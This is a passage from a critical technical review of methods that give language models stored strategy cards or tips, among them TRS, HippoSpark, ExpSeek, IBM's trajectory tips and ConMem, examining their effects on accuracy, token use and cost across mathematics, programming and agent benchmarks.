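The plain prompt, Normal, would be the fairest test of the cards because it doesn't mention length. It contains the card and the instruction to ignore irrelevant hints. Zhao and colleagues compared it with Short, Draft and two milder requests to save tokens, but they published the results only as curves. They chose Short for Doubao because it gave the best balance of length and accuracy, and Draft for GPT-OSS-120B because it was the most accurate and still kept answers short. The wording therefore affected both models' results, and part of the effect attributed to the cards in the main table comes from the prompt.

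Two other experiments suggest how large that part could be for Doubao. One tested retrieval methods on 1,000 mathematics problems. Doubao Seed 2.0 averaged 2,240 output tokens both without cards and with cards chosen by BM25, but the cards lowered its accuracy from 95.9% to 95.5%. Embedding retrieval lowered accuracy to 94.8% and hybrid retrieval to 95.2%, both with slightly longer output. Using no cards was more accurate than all three methods, and it was also cheaper because the prompt was shorter.

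The other experiment, on contest problems, gave every model the same prompt. Doubao Seed 1.8 wrote only 4.9% less, compared with 59.1% less in the main test. Neither experiment isolates the effect of the prompt, since the retrieval test used a newer Doubao model and the contest test used harder problems and a smaller library. But the difference between a 59% reduction and one of 5% or nothing is large, and the token budget is the most likely explanation.

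The comparison with TALE-EP can't show whether the cards made Doubao write less. TALE-EP uses the model's own estimate as the budget, while Zhao and colleagues describe the Short prompt as enforcing a tighter one. Doubao wrote less with cards than with TALE-EP, but a tighter budget alone might have had the same effect. A better experiment would run each prompt with a matching card, an unrelated card and no card, keeping the budget the same throughout.

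The programming results are stronger evidence for the cards, because the model received only the cards and the problem, with no request to be brief. Output still fell by 15.5% for Gemini, 10.3% for Doubao and 33.9% for GPT-4o-mini, though it rose by 1.9% for GPT-OSS-120B. Gemini also used fewer tokens in the separate retrieval test, averaging 16,491 with hybrid retrieval and 20,206 without cards, with accuracy at 72.0% in both cases. The terse style of the cards may have encouraged shorter answers, and a test with unrelated cards would have shown whether it did. Still, the most credible estimate in the paper is a saving of 10% to 15% on programming for a model with long outputs.

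A user who wants shorter answers also has alternatives that need no library. Hosseini, Nawathe and colleagues (2026), in *Early Stopping for Large Reasoning Models via Confidence Dynamics*, repeatedly ask a model for an interim answer and stop the reasoning once the model is confident or its confidence has been unstable for too long. This cut total token use by 25% to 50% with accuracy close to that of full-length reasoning, and it often saved more when they combined it with Chain of Draft. But it requires access to the probabilities of the model's output tokens and control over when reasoning ends. Many commercial services don't provide both, while a card works wherever the user can edit the prompt.

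### Hard problems

Zhao and colleagues argue that cards help most on hard problems. They measure difficulty by the number of thinking tokens the model used without cards, and compare results for problems above 2,000 tokens, above 4,000 and so on up to 12,000. In the hardest group, cards cut Doubao's thinking from about 12,000 tokens to about 5,000 while its accuracy stayed high. GPT-OSS-120B's thinking fell from about 15,000 tokens to 7,000, and its accuracy rose from about 45% to about 80%.

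A gain of 35 points is hard to reconcile with the main result, in which GPT-OSS-120B scored 93.7% both with and without cards. If the groups come from the same test, then for every additional hard problem the model solved with cards, it must have failed an easier one that it had solved without them. The hardest group can contain at most about a tenth of the problems, because the model averaged only 1,257 output tokens over the whole test. The losses could therefore be a small enough share of the easier problems to go unnoticed.

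At least part of the gain comes from how the groups were formed. The length of a model's reasoning varies between runs, and failed attempts tend to be long. On problems from AIME, an American mathematics contest, Hosseini and colleagues found that correct attempts by the small model Qwen3-4B averaged 12,000 tokens and incorrect ones more than 25,000. Choosing problems on which the run without cards was very long therefore picks out many runs that happened to go badly. A second run without cards would probably also be shorter and more accurate on those problems.

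The comparison with brevity prompts is fairer, because neither those runs nor the card runs were used in the selection. Above 10,000 tokens, GPT-OSS-120B did worse with TALE-EP or Chain of Draft than with direct prompting, but better with cards. Its default prompt with cards contains the Chain of Draft instruction, so the two conditions differ mainly in the card. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar pattern with GPT-4o-mini and Gemini 3 Pro, whose accuracy on hard problems fell sharply with Chain of Draft but not with TRS. This is the best evidence on mathematics that the cards contribute something. A model that has to be brief may skip steps it needs, and a card can supply some of them.

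The paper also compares TRS with a prompt based on NoWait, a method that blocks words such as "wait", which often begin a detour, while the model generates text. The prompt only asks the model to avoid such words, and its list includes "check" and "verify", so it's a weak stand-in for the original method.

### Why a small library can be worse than none

To separate the effects of card format and library size, Zhao and colleagues tested both on the same 500 mathematics problems, each worth 0.2 points.

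| Retrieved text | Doubao | GPT-OSS-120B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 92.8% | 90.6% |
| Raw examples | 92.0% | 87.2% |
| Raw reasoning | 91.0% | 89.8% |
| Free-form summaries | 91.6% | 86.2% |
| Library of 2,500 cards | 91.2% | 85.2% |
| Library of 10,000 cards | 91.8% | 89.2% |
| Library of 30,000 cards | 90.6% | 87.4% |
| Library of 60,000 cards | 92.2% | 90.8% |
| Library of 93,000 cards | 92.6% | 91.2% |

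With 2,500 cards, Doubao got eight more questions wrong than it did without any, and GPT-OSS-120B got 27 more wrong. With the full library, both models did about as well as with no cards: Doubao answered one fewer question correctly and GPT-OSS-120B three more. Accuracy also fell on both models when the library grew from 10,000 cards to 30,000, by six and nine questions, so a difference of three questions means very little.

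Zhao and colleagues conclude that structured cards work when the library covers enough problems. Their figures support the claim about coverage better than the claim about structure. The paper doesn't give the sizes of the libraries of raw examples, raw reasoning and summaries. If those also covered 2,500 problems, the five-field card was the worst format for GPT-OSS-120B and nearly the worst for Doubao. Scores also changed with the summariser. When GPT-5-mini wrote the free-form summaries instead of Gemini, GPT-OSS-120B's score rose from 86.2% to 89.6% and Doubao's fell from 91.6% to 89.4%.

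Raw reasoning has also done better in other work. *RAG over Thinking Traces Can Improve Reasoning Tasks* (2026) reports that retrieving old reasoning records helped models much more than retrieving from general collections of text. The reasoning collection held about 59,000 records, close to the size at which TRS cards stopped doing harm. The benefit depended heavily on which model had written the records.

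A small library probably does harm because TRS, like ReasoningBank, accepts the best match however poor it is. With only 2,500 cards, the best match will often concern a different method. *When Does Longer Reasoning Help?* (2026) measured the effect of such a mismatch directly. Four models attempted 35 hard mathematics problems three times each. They received a short sketch of a strategy for the problem, a sketch for another problem in the same area, or no sketch.

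| Model | Solved with no sketch | With another problem's sketch | With the right sketch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Muse Spark 1.2 | 24 of 105 | 13 | 48 |
| GPT-5.4 | 41 of 105 | 38 | 81 |
| GPT-5.5 | 83 of 105 | 77 | 104 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 45 of 105 | 41 | 73 |

The right sketch helped a lot, but it was written for the exact problem being solved, so its gain is an upper limit on what a retrieved card could achieve. The wrong sketch lowered the scores of all four models. Most of these losses were small, but they fit the pattern in the TRS library test that extra text about mathematics doesn't help unless it contains the right idea.

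*Scaffolding, Not Stronger Reasoning* found that published TRS-style cards for DeepMath raised accuracy by 10.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, 4.2 for GPT-5.4 and 0.6 for GPT-5.5, but the library included cards written from the test problems themselves. After those cards were removed, the gains disappeared, and GPT-5.5 did 2.6 points worse with cards than without. Zhao and colleagues kept their source and test problems apart, so the gain they report for GPT-4o-mini on mathematics is much smaller, at 1.8 points.

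The same study used manual audits to find out how cards mislead GPT-5.5. Many of the failures came from partly applicable cards. Some introduced a needless caveat or a different convention, and others led the model to analyse the wrong limiting case or change the meaning of a symbol partway through. Telling the model to ignore irrelevant cards offers little protection against these errors, because a partly applicable card looks relevant.

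The number of cards needed depends on how varied the tasks are. *Reason Wide, Not Deep* (2026) tested skills distilled from about 50 training episodes on four sets of agent tasks that are much more uniform than DeepMath. The skills recovered at least 55% of the accuracy that GPT-5.4-mini lost when reasoning was switched off, and the model still wrote 2.9 to 4.5 times fewer output tokens than with reasoning on. In one household simulation, one rule in the skill was that a request for a "cool" object requires an explicit command to cool it with the fridge. This rule applies to every such request. A mathematics library needs far more cards because few problems share a single rule.

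The TRS results are evidence against adding the nearest card to every prompt when a collection has a few dozen or a few hundred cards on varied problems. A minimum similarity score might prevent most of the harm, but Zhao and colleagues don't test one and instead let the model decide whether to use the card.

### Transfer to other problems and other models

In the main tests, the source and test problems come from the same collection. To try the cards on different problems, Zhao and colleagues built a library of 7,616 cards from older mathematics contests and tested five models on 120 questions from five recent ones. Because they ran each question 32 times without cards and eight times with a card, they call the comparison descriptive.

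| Model | Change in accuracy | Change in output tokens | Change in cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doubao 1.8 | +1.88 points | −4.9% | −2.8% |
| Doubao 2.0 Pro | −1.11 points | −17.5% | −15.7% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | +0.92 points | +8.6% | +9.0% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | +0.50 points | −8.1% | −6.5% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | −0.60 points | −5.3% | −4.3% |

Accuracy improved in 13 of the 25 pairings of a model with a contest, about what chance would produce if the cards had no effect. Cost fell in 20 of the 25. The average accuracy gain is 0.3 points, almost entirely from the first AIME contest of 2024, where accuracy rose by 2.54 points. That contest has 15 questions, while the three newest have 30 each, and average accuracy fell slightly on all three. If every question counts equally, the average gain is 0.06 points.

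The savings are also less consistent than they appear from the count of 20. Average cost across the five models rose by 4.9% on AIME 2025, 7.3% on AIME 2026 and 7.1% on the November 2025 Harvard–MIT tournament. A few large increases must have outweighed a greater number of decreases.

In one test, the models were deliberately given unsuitable cards: they received mathematics cards while classifying short texts, for instance by sentiment or news topic. Doubao's accuracy fell by an average of 1.0 point and its cost rose by 75.9%. GPT-OSS-120B's cost rose by 59.2%, but its accuracy increased by 1.75 points. Mathematics cards can hardly have taught it to classify news, so another part of the prompt, or chance, must be responsible. Other improvements of a point or two therefore should not automatically be credited to a card's content. An agent that handles both simple and difficult requests should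 decide whether it needs a card before retrieving one.

Cards also helped models other than the one whose attempts they came from. Zhao and colleagues gave Doubao cards from GPT-OSS-120B's attempts and vice versa. Both models kept most of the benefit on hard problems, which makes it practical to build a library with a strong model and use it with a cheaper one. Cards from a model's own attempts usually gave the highest accuracy, while cards from the other model sometimes shortened the output more. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a model works better with cards in its own style. However, Gemini Flash wrote both sets of cards, so any advantage is more likely to come from the methods and mistakes in the attempts than from the wording.

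## HippoSpark: supplying a card only at the step where the model is stuck

HippoSpark, a system from Liu and colleagues, lets the model start without a card and searches for one only when the model gets stuck. TRS and ReasoningBank choose cards before the model starts work, using only the text of the task. Liu and colleagues argue that this is too early, because models tend to fail at one particular step, where several next moves look plausible, and the problem statement doesn't show which step that will be.

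One example in the HippoSpark paper is a problem about joining the corners of a regular 24-sided polygon in pairs. A search based on the whole problem finds another geometry problem involving equal lengths, whose solution uses similar triangles. But the difficulty in the polygon problem is counting the pairings, so that solution doesn't help.

Liu and colleagues argue for waiting until the model is stuck mostly because they expect a description of the current difficulty to be a better search query for finding the right card than the problem statement. Early advice can also work well if it is right, as the sketch experiment in the previous section showed.

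### The card and the loop

A HippoSpark card has three parts: a trigger, which describes a situation and the next goal; a strategy cue, which names the move to make; and supporting knowledge, such as a formula, a constraint or a check. A model reads successful and failed attempts, marks the turning points and writes a card for each. The open-weight model Qwen3-32B wrote 406 cards, averaging 360 tokens each, from 100 old AIME problems.

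In Liu and colleagues' main example, the model has to minimise aᵃ(1 − a)¹⁻ᵃ, where a lies between 0 and 1.

| Stage | What happens |
|---|---|
| Assess the state | The expression is a product with the variable in the exponents. The next goal is a form whose minimum is easier to find. |
| Decide whether the next move is clear | No routine operation reaches that goal, so the system searches for a card. |
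| Retrieve | The card's situation is a product with variables in the exponents. Its cue is to take logarithms, and its supporting knowledge is the rules for logarithms. |
| Propose a move | Set y = aᵃ(1 − a)¹⁻ᵃ, so that log y = a log a + (1 − a) log(1 − a). |
| Verify | Logarithms need positive numbers, and both a and 1 − a are positive. The system accepts the move. |
| Discard | The equation for log y stays in the solution. The card does not. |

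The remaining steps are routine and need no card. The derivative of log y is log a − log(1 − a), which is zero at a = 1/2, so the minimum of the expression is 1/2. If the verifier had rejected the move, the model would have assessed the state again using the verifier's feedback.

HippoSpark retrieves at most one card per search, and normally only if the card's similarity score passes 0.7. TRS and ReasoningBank have no such threshold. In a separate call, the model then adapts the card to the current problem and may fill gaps from its own knowledge. Only the resulting move is added to the solution.

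### Results on mathematics, science and programming

Liu and colleagues tested HippoSpark on AIME problems from 2024 and 2025, GPQA-Diamond's difficult science questions and BigCodeBench-Hard's programming tasks. The cards came from separate problems, and the library stayed fixed during the test. Each cell below gives the percentage solved with plain prompting, then with the loop but no cards, then with the full system.

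| Benchmark | Qwen3-32B | Qwen3-14B | GPT-5.4-mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| AIME 2024 | 25.3 → 39.3 → 48.7 | 24.0 → 38.7 → 42.0 | 27.3 → 38.7 → 50.7 |
| AIME 2025 | 14.7 → 25.3 → 31.3 | 21.3 → 24.7 → 30.0 | 25.3 → 34.7 → 41.3 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 52 → 52 → 56 | 47 → 49 → 54 | 53 → 61 → 67 |
| BigCodeBench-Hard | 23.1 → 23.1 → 27.2 | 20.7 → 19.4 → 21.0 | 24.4 → 29.0 → 33.6 |
| Average | 28.7 → 34.9 → 40.9 | 28.3 → 33.0 → 36.8 | 32.6 → 40.9 → 48.3 |

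The strongest alternative with Qwen3-32B was Self-Refine, in which the model criticises and revises its own answer. It averaged 31.7%. The strongest alternative with the other two models was an instruction to reason step by step, which averaged 30.5% with Qwen3-14B and 37.7% with GPT-5.4-mini.

ReasoningBank averaged 26.2%, 25.6% and 30.6%, below plain prompting with all three models. With Qwen3-32B it did slightly better than plain prompting on both AIME sets, but worse on GPQA-Diamond (41% against 52%) and BigCodeBench-Hard (16.7% against 23.1%). The science library came from only 57 problems and the programming library from 40, so many items were probably poor matches for the problems they were used on. The two Qwen models also wrote weak items. For a problem about a recursive function, Qwen3-32B's items were to understand the definition, compute some values, find the pattern and apply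 it. Those items would have been of little use at any point in a solution, so ReasoningBank's low score isn't clear evidence against choosing cards at the start.

### How much the cards add to the loop

The middle figure in each cell separates the loop's effect from that of the cards. With Qwen3-32B, the loop alone raised the average by 6.2 points and the cards added another 6.0. The cards contributed 3.8 of the 8.5 points gained with Qwen3-14B and 7.4 of the 15.7 gained with GPT-5.4-mini. Slightly more than half of each model's gain therefore came from the loop rather than from stored experience. Part of the loop's gain on AIME may come from access to Python for calculations, which the descriptions of the plain baselines don't mention.

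The cards raised the score in all twelve model-benchmark pairings. Some gains are small, and Liu and colleagues ran no significance tests. On AIME 2024, Qwen3-32B got 14 more attempts right out of 150 with the cards than without them.

Using a card also adds a model call, which could help by itself, but an experiment with incomplete cards suggests that the extra call isn't enough. Without cards, Qwen3-32B solved 39.3% of AIME 2024 and 25.3% of AIME 2025. Its results were similar with only the strategy cue (42.0% and 24.0%) or only the supporting knowledge (39.3% and 26.0%), but rose to 48.7% and 31.3% with complete cards. A model can know that it should take logarithms and still get the algebra wrong, or have the logarithm rules without knowing when to use them.

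Adapting the card matters as much as finding it. In another variant, the system retrieved cards at the same kind of difficult step but pasted them into the solution and left them there. Qwen3-32B then solved 36.0% of AIME 2024 and 28.0% of AIME 2025, no better on average than without cards. It also took about twice as many steps. GPT-5.4-mini gained 6.0 and 1.3 points from pasted cards, but 12.0 and 6.7 with the full method.

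HippoSpark's small library helped on AIME, whereas a TRS library of 2,500 cards lowered accuracy. The threshold and the adaptation call probably explain some of the difference. Individual steps, such as taking a logarithm or substituting coordinates after a rotation, may also recur more often than whole problems. But the library has to cover the subject. Biology had only 20 to 28 cards, and Liu and colleagues lowered the threshold to 0.6 there so that the system would retrieve any. Qwen3-14B's biology score fell from 69.0% without cards to 59.5% with them, although the set of questions is small.

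Qwen3-32B retrieved at least one card in all but 32 of 300 AIME attempts. Cards helped most when the model needed only a few, and the benefit became unreliable after about five requests. On the polygon problem, the model's first query correctly described the pairing difficulty, but its query two turns later was about triangles and tangents. The system searches using the model's own description of its difficulty and can't correct a mistaken one, so it found cards that fitted the query and led the model further from the solution.

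### Tokens, calls and delay

Liu and colleagues counted tokens for Qwen3-32B. The last column of the table assumes that output tokens cost five times as much as input tokens, with no caching.

| Method on AIME 2024 | Input tokens | Output tokens | Solved | Cost relative to plain prompting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain prompting | 212 | 2,351 | 25.3% | 1.0 |
| ReasoningBank | 679 | 2,042 | 26.0% | 0.9 |
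| Self-Refine | 2,958 | 3,433 | 30.7% | 1.7 |
| HippoSpark | 54,029 | 4,333 | 48.7% | 6.3 |

On AIME 2025, HippoSpark used 90,450 input tokens and 5,744 output tokens per problem, which cost about eight times as much as plain prompting. The cost per solved problem was 3.3 times that of plain prompting on AIME 2024 and 3.8 times on AIME 2025. Most of the input comes from the main reasoning calls, which process the state of the solution again at every step. Caching would help, but even if every input token cost a tenth of the normal price, a problem would still cost more than twice as much as with plain prompting. The calls that retrieve and adapt cards cost more on their own than a full answer from plain prompting.

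An ordinary step needs at least two model calls, one to assess the state and propose a move, and another to verify the move. A step with a card usually needs two more, one to write the query and another to adapt the card. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that this makes the system slower but don't report the number of calls or the delay per problem.

HippoSpark's extra computation achieves more than repeated plain attempts would. With five plain attempts per problem, Qwen3-32B solved only 26.7% of AIME 2024 at least once, so even a perfect method for picking the right answer from the five would leave it far behind HippoSpark.

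Liu and colleagues switched off the Qwen models' thinking mode, in which a model reasons at length before answering, because it often made them ignore the format the loop requires. HippoSpark reached 48.7% on AIME 2024 and 31.3% on AIME 2025. Qwen3-32B scores much higher with thinking on, at 81.4% and 72.9%, according to the *Qwen3 Technical Report* (2025).

Thinking is also expensive, but probably no more so than HippoSpark. *Thinking-Free Policy Initialization Makes Distilled Reasoning Models More Effective and Efficient Reasoners* (2025) reports results for Qwen3-4B, a model with an eighth as many parameters. With thinking on, it solved 73.6% of AIME 2024 problems using about 18,000 output tokens per problem, and 68.3% of AIME 2025 problems using about 22,300. At the same token prices, that costs 19% more than HippoSpark on AIME 2024 and 6% less on AIME 2025, but a 4B model is normally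 much cheaper per token.

HippoSpark is therefore a poor choice for a small budget of tokens or calls. A user who has the budget for it on mathematics problems should try thinking mode first. The experiments don't show whether the cards would still help a model that already reasons at length. GPT-5.4-mini can reason internally, but its baseline score of 27.3% on AIME 2024 suggests that it did little internal reasoning in these experiments.

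### Choosing cards before or during an agent's run

HippoSpark differs from ReasoningBank in its cards, loop and threshold as well as its timing. Lin, Wang and colleagues (2026) isolate the effect of timing better in *Just-in-Time Skill Retrieval via Long-Horizon State Tracking*. They tested retrieval on AppWorld, a benchmark in which agents carry out tasks in simulated apps such as email and payment services. At the same points in each run, they checked whether the top three skills retrieved included one that suited the current stage. They did 11.5% of the time when the search was based on the original instruction and 38.5% when it was based on the current context.

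Although retrieval improved greatly, task completion rose by only 2.9 and 5.6 points on the first two difficulty levels and fell by 2.1 points on the third. Lin and colleagues explain that a skill can fit the current screen and still be wrong for the task. Instructions for looking up a passport number, for example, are useless once the agent has saved the number. *Recursive Experiential-Working Memory Evolution for Long-Horizon Agent Harnesses* (2026) similarly criticizes AutoGuide for selecting guidelines based on what the agent currently sees rather than what it has already achieved.

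Adding the full history to the query lowered the retrieval success rate to 34.6% and made the query much longer. A short record worked better. It listed the goal, the interfaces already used and the failures so far, and it reduced repeated exploration and actions that conflicted with earlier progress.

### ExpSeek: guidance when a web agent is uncertain

HippoSpark needs a model call to decide whether the model is stuck. Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *ExpSeek*, use a cheaper signal for agents that search the web. They measure the agent's uncertainty from the probabilities it assigned to possible next tokens while writing its response. For each token, the entropy is

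H = −Σ p log p,

where the sum runs over all possible next tokens. It is zero when the model is certain and about 0.69 when it is split evenly between two tokens. ExpSeek averages H over the whole response.

To set the trigger, Zhang and colleagues labelled steps from past runs as correct or incorrect and estimated the entropy above which a step is more likely to be wrong. For Qwen3-8B's search steps, the estimate lies between 0.314 and 0.413. The agent gets no guidance below that range and always gets it above. Within the range, the chance of guidance rises steadily with entropy, reaching about 36% at 0.35. Final answers have their own range, and the system never intervenes twice in a row.

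Entropy is a weak signal of error in search steps. A randomly chosen wrong step has higher entropy than a randomly chosen correct one only 62% of the time, compared with 72% for final answers. Entropy can also be high when an agent is exploring several reasonable options.

Each ExpSeek card records a past behaviour, the mistake in it and guidance for avoiding that mistake. When the trigger fires, a second model reads the run so far, picks relevant cards and writes advice for the current step. In one case, the agent had to count the Universal films that had earned over $1 billion since 2020. Without guidance, it answered three because it included a Spider-Man film that Sony distributed. With guidance, it looked for a list that named each film's distributor and found the correct answer, two.

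HippoSpark raised average accuracy across four benchmarks from 32.2% to 41.5% with Qwen3-8B and from 37.8% to 45.3% with Qwen3-32B. An improved version of ReasoningBank reached 34.8% and 39.3% with the same two models. HippoSpark also increased the number of steps and the time per question. With Qwen3-8B, they rose from 4.5 steps and 67 seconds to 5.8 steps and 128 seconds on GAIA, and from 3.3 steps and 51 seconds to 5.7 steps and 144 seconds on xbench, another set of search questions. Giving guidance at every permitted step took more than twice as long as using the entropy trigger on both benchmarks, with similar accuracy.

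The second model, which has 235 billion parameters, accounts for most of the gain. When the system pasted in the most similar stored card instead, Qwen3-8B's accuracy rose only from 29.1% to 30.9% on GAIA and from 25.6% to 27.8% on xbench. The improved ReasoningBank, which supplies its advice at the start, did about as well, with 32.0% and 28.0%. Supplying a card at the right step therefore helped little unless a model adapted it. The second model can be much smaller, though, since a 4B model raised Qwen3-32B's accuracy by 5.2 points on GAIA and 9.7 on xbench.

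An entropy trigger also requires access to the model's token probabilities. Errors in the environment are a simpler signal, because the software can detect them without a model call. *Agent Memory Distillation* (Kim, Kim and Hwang, 2026) gives small agents strategies and worked examples at the start, and adds notes on a tool only after a call to that tool fails. For coding agents, *REM* (2026) similarly holds back its most detailed record until a test fails.

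## Tips and cards for tool-using agents and agent teams

A single task on AppWorld, a benchmark of simulated apps, may require an agent to log in to two services, fetch a long list page by page, add up amounts and send a payment. Each step may have succeeded or failed in a different past run. A memory system therefore has to split old runs into pieces that fit new tasks, then choose several that work together in one prompt.

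### From an outcome back to a decision

An agent that fails at step 15 may have made its mistake at step 3. *Trajectory-Informed Memory Generation for Self-Improving Agent Systems* (Fang, Isahagian and colleagues, 2026) describes an IBM Research system that looks for that earlier step. A model reads the agent's reasoning in a finished run and labels each passage as analysis, planning, checking or reflection. It works out how the run ended, using the benchmark's verdict if there is one and otherwise the agent's own remarks about errors and corrections, then traces backwards from that outcome to look for its cause.

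When a run fails, the model names an immediate cause, a proximate cause and a root cause. Suppose an agent tries to check out at an online shop and gets an error. The immediate cause is that the account has no payment method. The proximate cause is the agent's decision to check out without looking for one, and the root cause might be a plan from several steps earlier that assumed the account was ready. The system writes both a specific and a general tip from the same run. A tip about payment methods helps only at checkouts, while a tip about checking prerequisites could also help with a bank transfer. Fang and colleagues don't report how often the model identifies the right decision, so the method carries the same risk as ReasoningBank's explanations of failure.

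The type of tip depends on how the run went.

| Tip | Source | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Strategy | A run without errors or wasted steps | Before checkout, confirm that the cart has items and that the account has a shipping address and a payment method. |
| Recovery | A run in which the agent hit an error and fixed it | If checkout fails for lack of a payment method, add one and then retry. Do not simply retry. |
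| Optimization | A successful run with wasted steps | To clear a cart, call empty_cart() once instead of removing the items one by one. |

Each tip also has a list of steps, a trigger, a priority and a link to the run it came from. Optimization tips look the most useful for a small budget. A system that sorts runs only into successes and failures could store the wasteful way of clearing a cart as a routine to follow, because the run succeeded.

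Fang and colleagues compare task-level tips, which come from a whole run, with subtask-level tips, for which a model splits the run into phases and writes two to four tips for each. For example, a run that finds the artist Spotify recommends most often splits into looking up the available commands, logging in, fetching the recommendations page by page and counting them. The login tips can then help an agent log in to a payment app. Before storing the tips, the system removes names and apps from the phase descriptions, groups descriptions with an embedding similarity of about 0.85 and has a model merge the tips in each group. If two tips contradict each other, the one from a successful run takes precedence.

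### Results on unseen tasks

AppWorld groups its tasks into scenarios, usually with three variants of the same request. Task goal completion is the percentage of tasks on which the agent passes every automated test of its actions and the apps' final state. Scenario goal completion is the percentage of scenarios in which the agent completes every variant. An agent that solved two of the three variants in every scenario would score 67% on tasks and 0% on scenarios.

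GPT-4.1 ran the agent and wrote the tips. The agent read its tips at the start and could take up to 30 steps. Some set-ups chose tips by embedding similarity, and one had a model read the task and pick them, which required an extra call. None of the tips came from the test tasks.

| Tips and how the system chose them | Task goal completion | Scenario goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.6% | 50.0% |
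| Subtask tips, chosen by a model | 73.2% | 64.3% |
| Subtask tips, similarity of at least 0.6 | 73.8% | 57.1% |
| Task-level tips, similarity of at least 0.6 | 72.0% | 62.5% |
| Task-level tips, similarity of at least 0.5 | 70.2% | 57.1% |
| Task-level tips, at least 0.5, three closest past tasks only | 66.7% | 48.2% |

The percentages correspond to 168 tasks in 56 scenarios. With subtask tips chosen by a model, the agent solved six more tasks but completed eight more scenarios, because its failures fell into fewer scenarios. It failed 51 tasks across 28 scenarios without tips, and 45 across 20 with them. Fang and colleagues take this as a sign that tips make the agent more consistent. Luck could also have contributed, since a failure that moves from one scenario to another can change the scenario score without changing the task score. Their headline result, a relative gain of 149% on hard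 scenarios, is a rise from four to ten out of 21, while the number of hard tasks solved rose from 34 to 37 out of 63.

The set-up in the last row of the table did worse than using no tips. Fang and colleagues suggest that the limit of three past tasks shut out relevant guidance. That could explain a smaller gain but not a loss, because the agent without tips had no guidance either. The closest tasks may have supplied misleading tips, or scores may vary this much between runs. The loss is five tasks, and the gains in the other rows range from one task to seven, so the ranking of the set-ups is uncertain. The gain in scenarios is larger, at eight, but it was five in the open-source version of the system, which scored 58.9% according to AgentToolkit's *Results* page.

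### Source tasks, easy tasks and cost

Fang and colleagues also tested the agent on the tasks that the tips came from, with subtask tips chosen by a model.

| Tasks | Task goal completion | Scenario goal completion |
|---|---|---|
| Unseen | 69.6% → 73.2% (+3.6) | 50.0% → 64.3% (+14.3) |
| Source tasks, train set | 86.7% → 91.1% (+4.4) | 73.3% → 83.3% (+10.0) |
| Source tasks, dev set | 77.2% → 89.5% (+12.3) | 47.4% → 73.7% (+26.3) |

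The results on source tasks show how an agent performs when it repeats a job with notes on its own earlier attempt. They matter to someone whose agent files the same report every month, but they aren't evidence of transfer. The dev set is small, and its gain of 26.3 points amounts to five scenarios.

The agent solved all 36 easy tasks in the train set without tips, so tips could not improve its accuracy there. With tips, it solved only 34, which lowered task completion from 100% to 94.4% and scenario completion from 100% to 83.3%. A difference of two tasks is small, but the tips came from the same tasks they failed to help with, so a poor match between tips and tasks is unlikely to explain the drop.

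Fang and colleagues publish no token counts. Their example tips are roughly 100 tokens each, so five of them would add about 500 tokens to the prompt at every turn. If cached text is billed at a tenth of the normal price, five tips over 20 turns cost about as much as 1,600 uncached input tokens, not counting the call that selects the tips. The technology site OmniAssist reports that in IBM's later study of eight models, tips raised gpt-oss-120b's task completion by 16.1 points and its token use by about 5%.

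### ConMem: signed cards for teams of agents

In a multi-agent system, several models take roles such as planner, executor and evaluator and pass messages to one another. The record of their work is long and includes disagreements and abandoned plans. In *ConMem*, Tan, Chen and colleagues (2026) distil these records into what they call strategy cards and add them to the agents' prompts, without changing the models, roles or order of messages.

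A card has up to four sections and one to four trigger phrases. In one of Tan and colleagues' examples, a team answering a trivia question checked only one of two subjects, linked them because they shared a name, and got the answer wrong. A card based on that failure might read as follows (the wording is invented).

| Section | Content |
|---|---|
| State: when the card applies | The answer depends on a link between two people or works with a shared name. |
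| Plan: the strategy | Establish the facts about each one separately before linking them. |
| Execution: how to carry it out | Run one search for each, and compare casts and dates. |
| Evaluation: what to check or avoid | Do not accept the link on evidence about only one of them. |

Each card is also labelled positive if it recommends a strategy or negative if, like this one, it warns against a mistake. To write a negative card, a model states the root cause of the failure, what went wrong, what the team should have done and a general lesson. The system skips failures that offer no lesson, such as server faults.

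Warnings have a cost of their own, because a card that steers a team away from a good strategy does damage. Tan and colleagues set out when a negative card is worth using. Let p be the probability that the strategy it warns against is harmful in the current task, L the loss from following a harmful strategy, G the loss from avoiding a good one, and C the cost of having the card in the prompt. The card is worth including if

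pL − (1 − p)G − C > 0, or p > (G + C) / (L + G).

If following a harmful strategy wastes 2,000 tokens, avoiding a good one wastes 1,000 and the card uses 200, a card warning against a strategy saves tokens on average only if the strategy is harmful more than 40% of the time. If both mistakes waste 2,000 tokens, the threshold rises to 55%. The inequality is a design principle, and the software doesn't calculate it for each card. Instead, the software admits positive and negative cards by the same quality score, which combines reliability, novelty, recency and expected usefulness. A card counts as reliable if its sections are complete and agree with one another and if its source run turned out well. The score doesn't include a test of the card on a second task.

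When a new card largely repeats an old one, a model merges the two into one short card, so duplicates don't build up as they do in ReasoningBank.

### Links, conflicts and the space in the prompt

ConMem stores links between cards and gives each link a strength between 0 and 1. A card *supports* another if it reinforces or extends the other's strategy, and *satisfies* another if it provides something the other requires. It *constrains* another if it adds a condition, and *conflicts* with another if they contradict each other. In the trivia example, a card that checks whether names match conflicts with one that checks roles and casts, because matching names can suggest a connection that the casts rule out. The software infers most links from similarity and shared words, and asks a model about unclear pairs.

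For a new task, ConMem ranks cards by their similarity to the task, triggers, quality, source, and whether they contain the sections the task seems to need. It then follows strong *supports* and *satisfies* links to add cards the search missed. It leaves out any card that conflicts with one already chosen, and includes a constraint only if its condition currently holds.

Next the system removes near-duplicates and resolves the remaining conflicts by keeping the card with the higher quality score. Tan and colleagues prove that this choice is optimal if the harm from including both cards is at least as great as the value of the weaker one. The proof assumes that the scores measure the cards' value for the current task. In practice the quality score is based on the card and its source run, so a well-written card from a successful run can displace one that suits the task better.

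The last step fits the surviving cards into the prompt. Cards can use the smaller of a fixed memory budget and the space left in the context window after the task, any retrieved evidence, the answer and a small margin. Suppose the window holds 8,000 tokens, the task takes 4,500, evidence 2,000, the answer 1,000 and the margin 100. That leaves 400 tokens for cards, even if the memory budget is 600. The system goes through the cards in order of quality. It adds each card in full if there is room, tries a shorter version if there isn't, and skips the card if neither fits.

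| Card | Full version | Short version | Space left | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 180 tokens | 80 tokens | 400 | Added in full |
| B | 150 tokens | 70 tokens | 220 | Added in full |
| C | 120 tokens | 60 tokens | 70 | Added in short form |
| D | 90 tokens | 40 tokens | 10 | Skipped |

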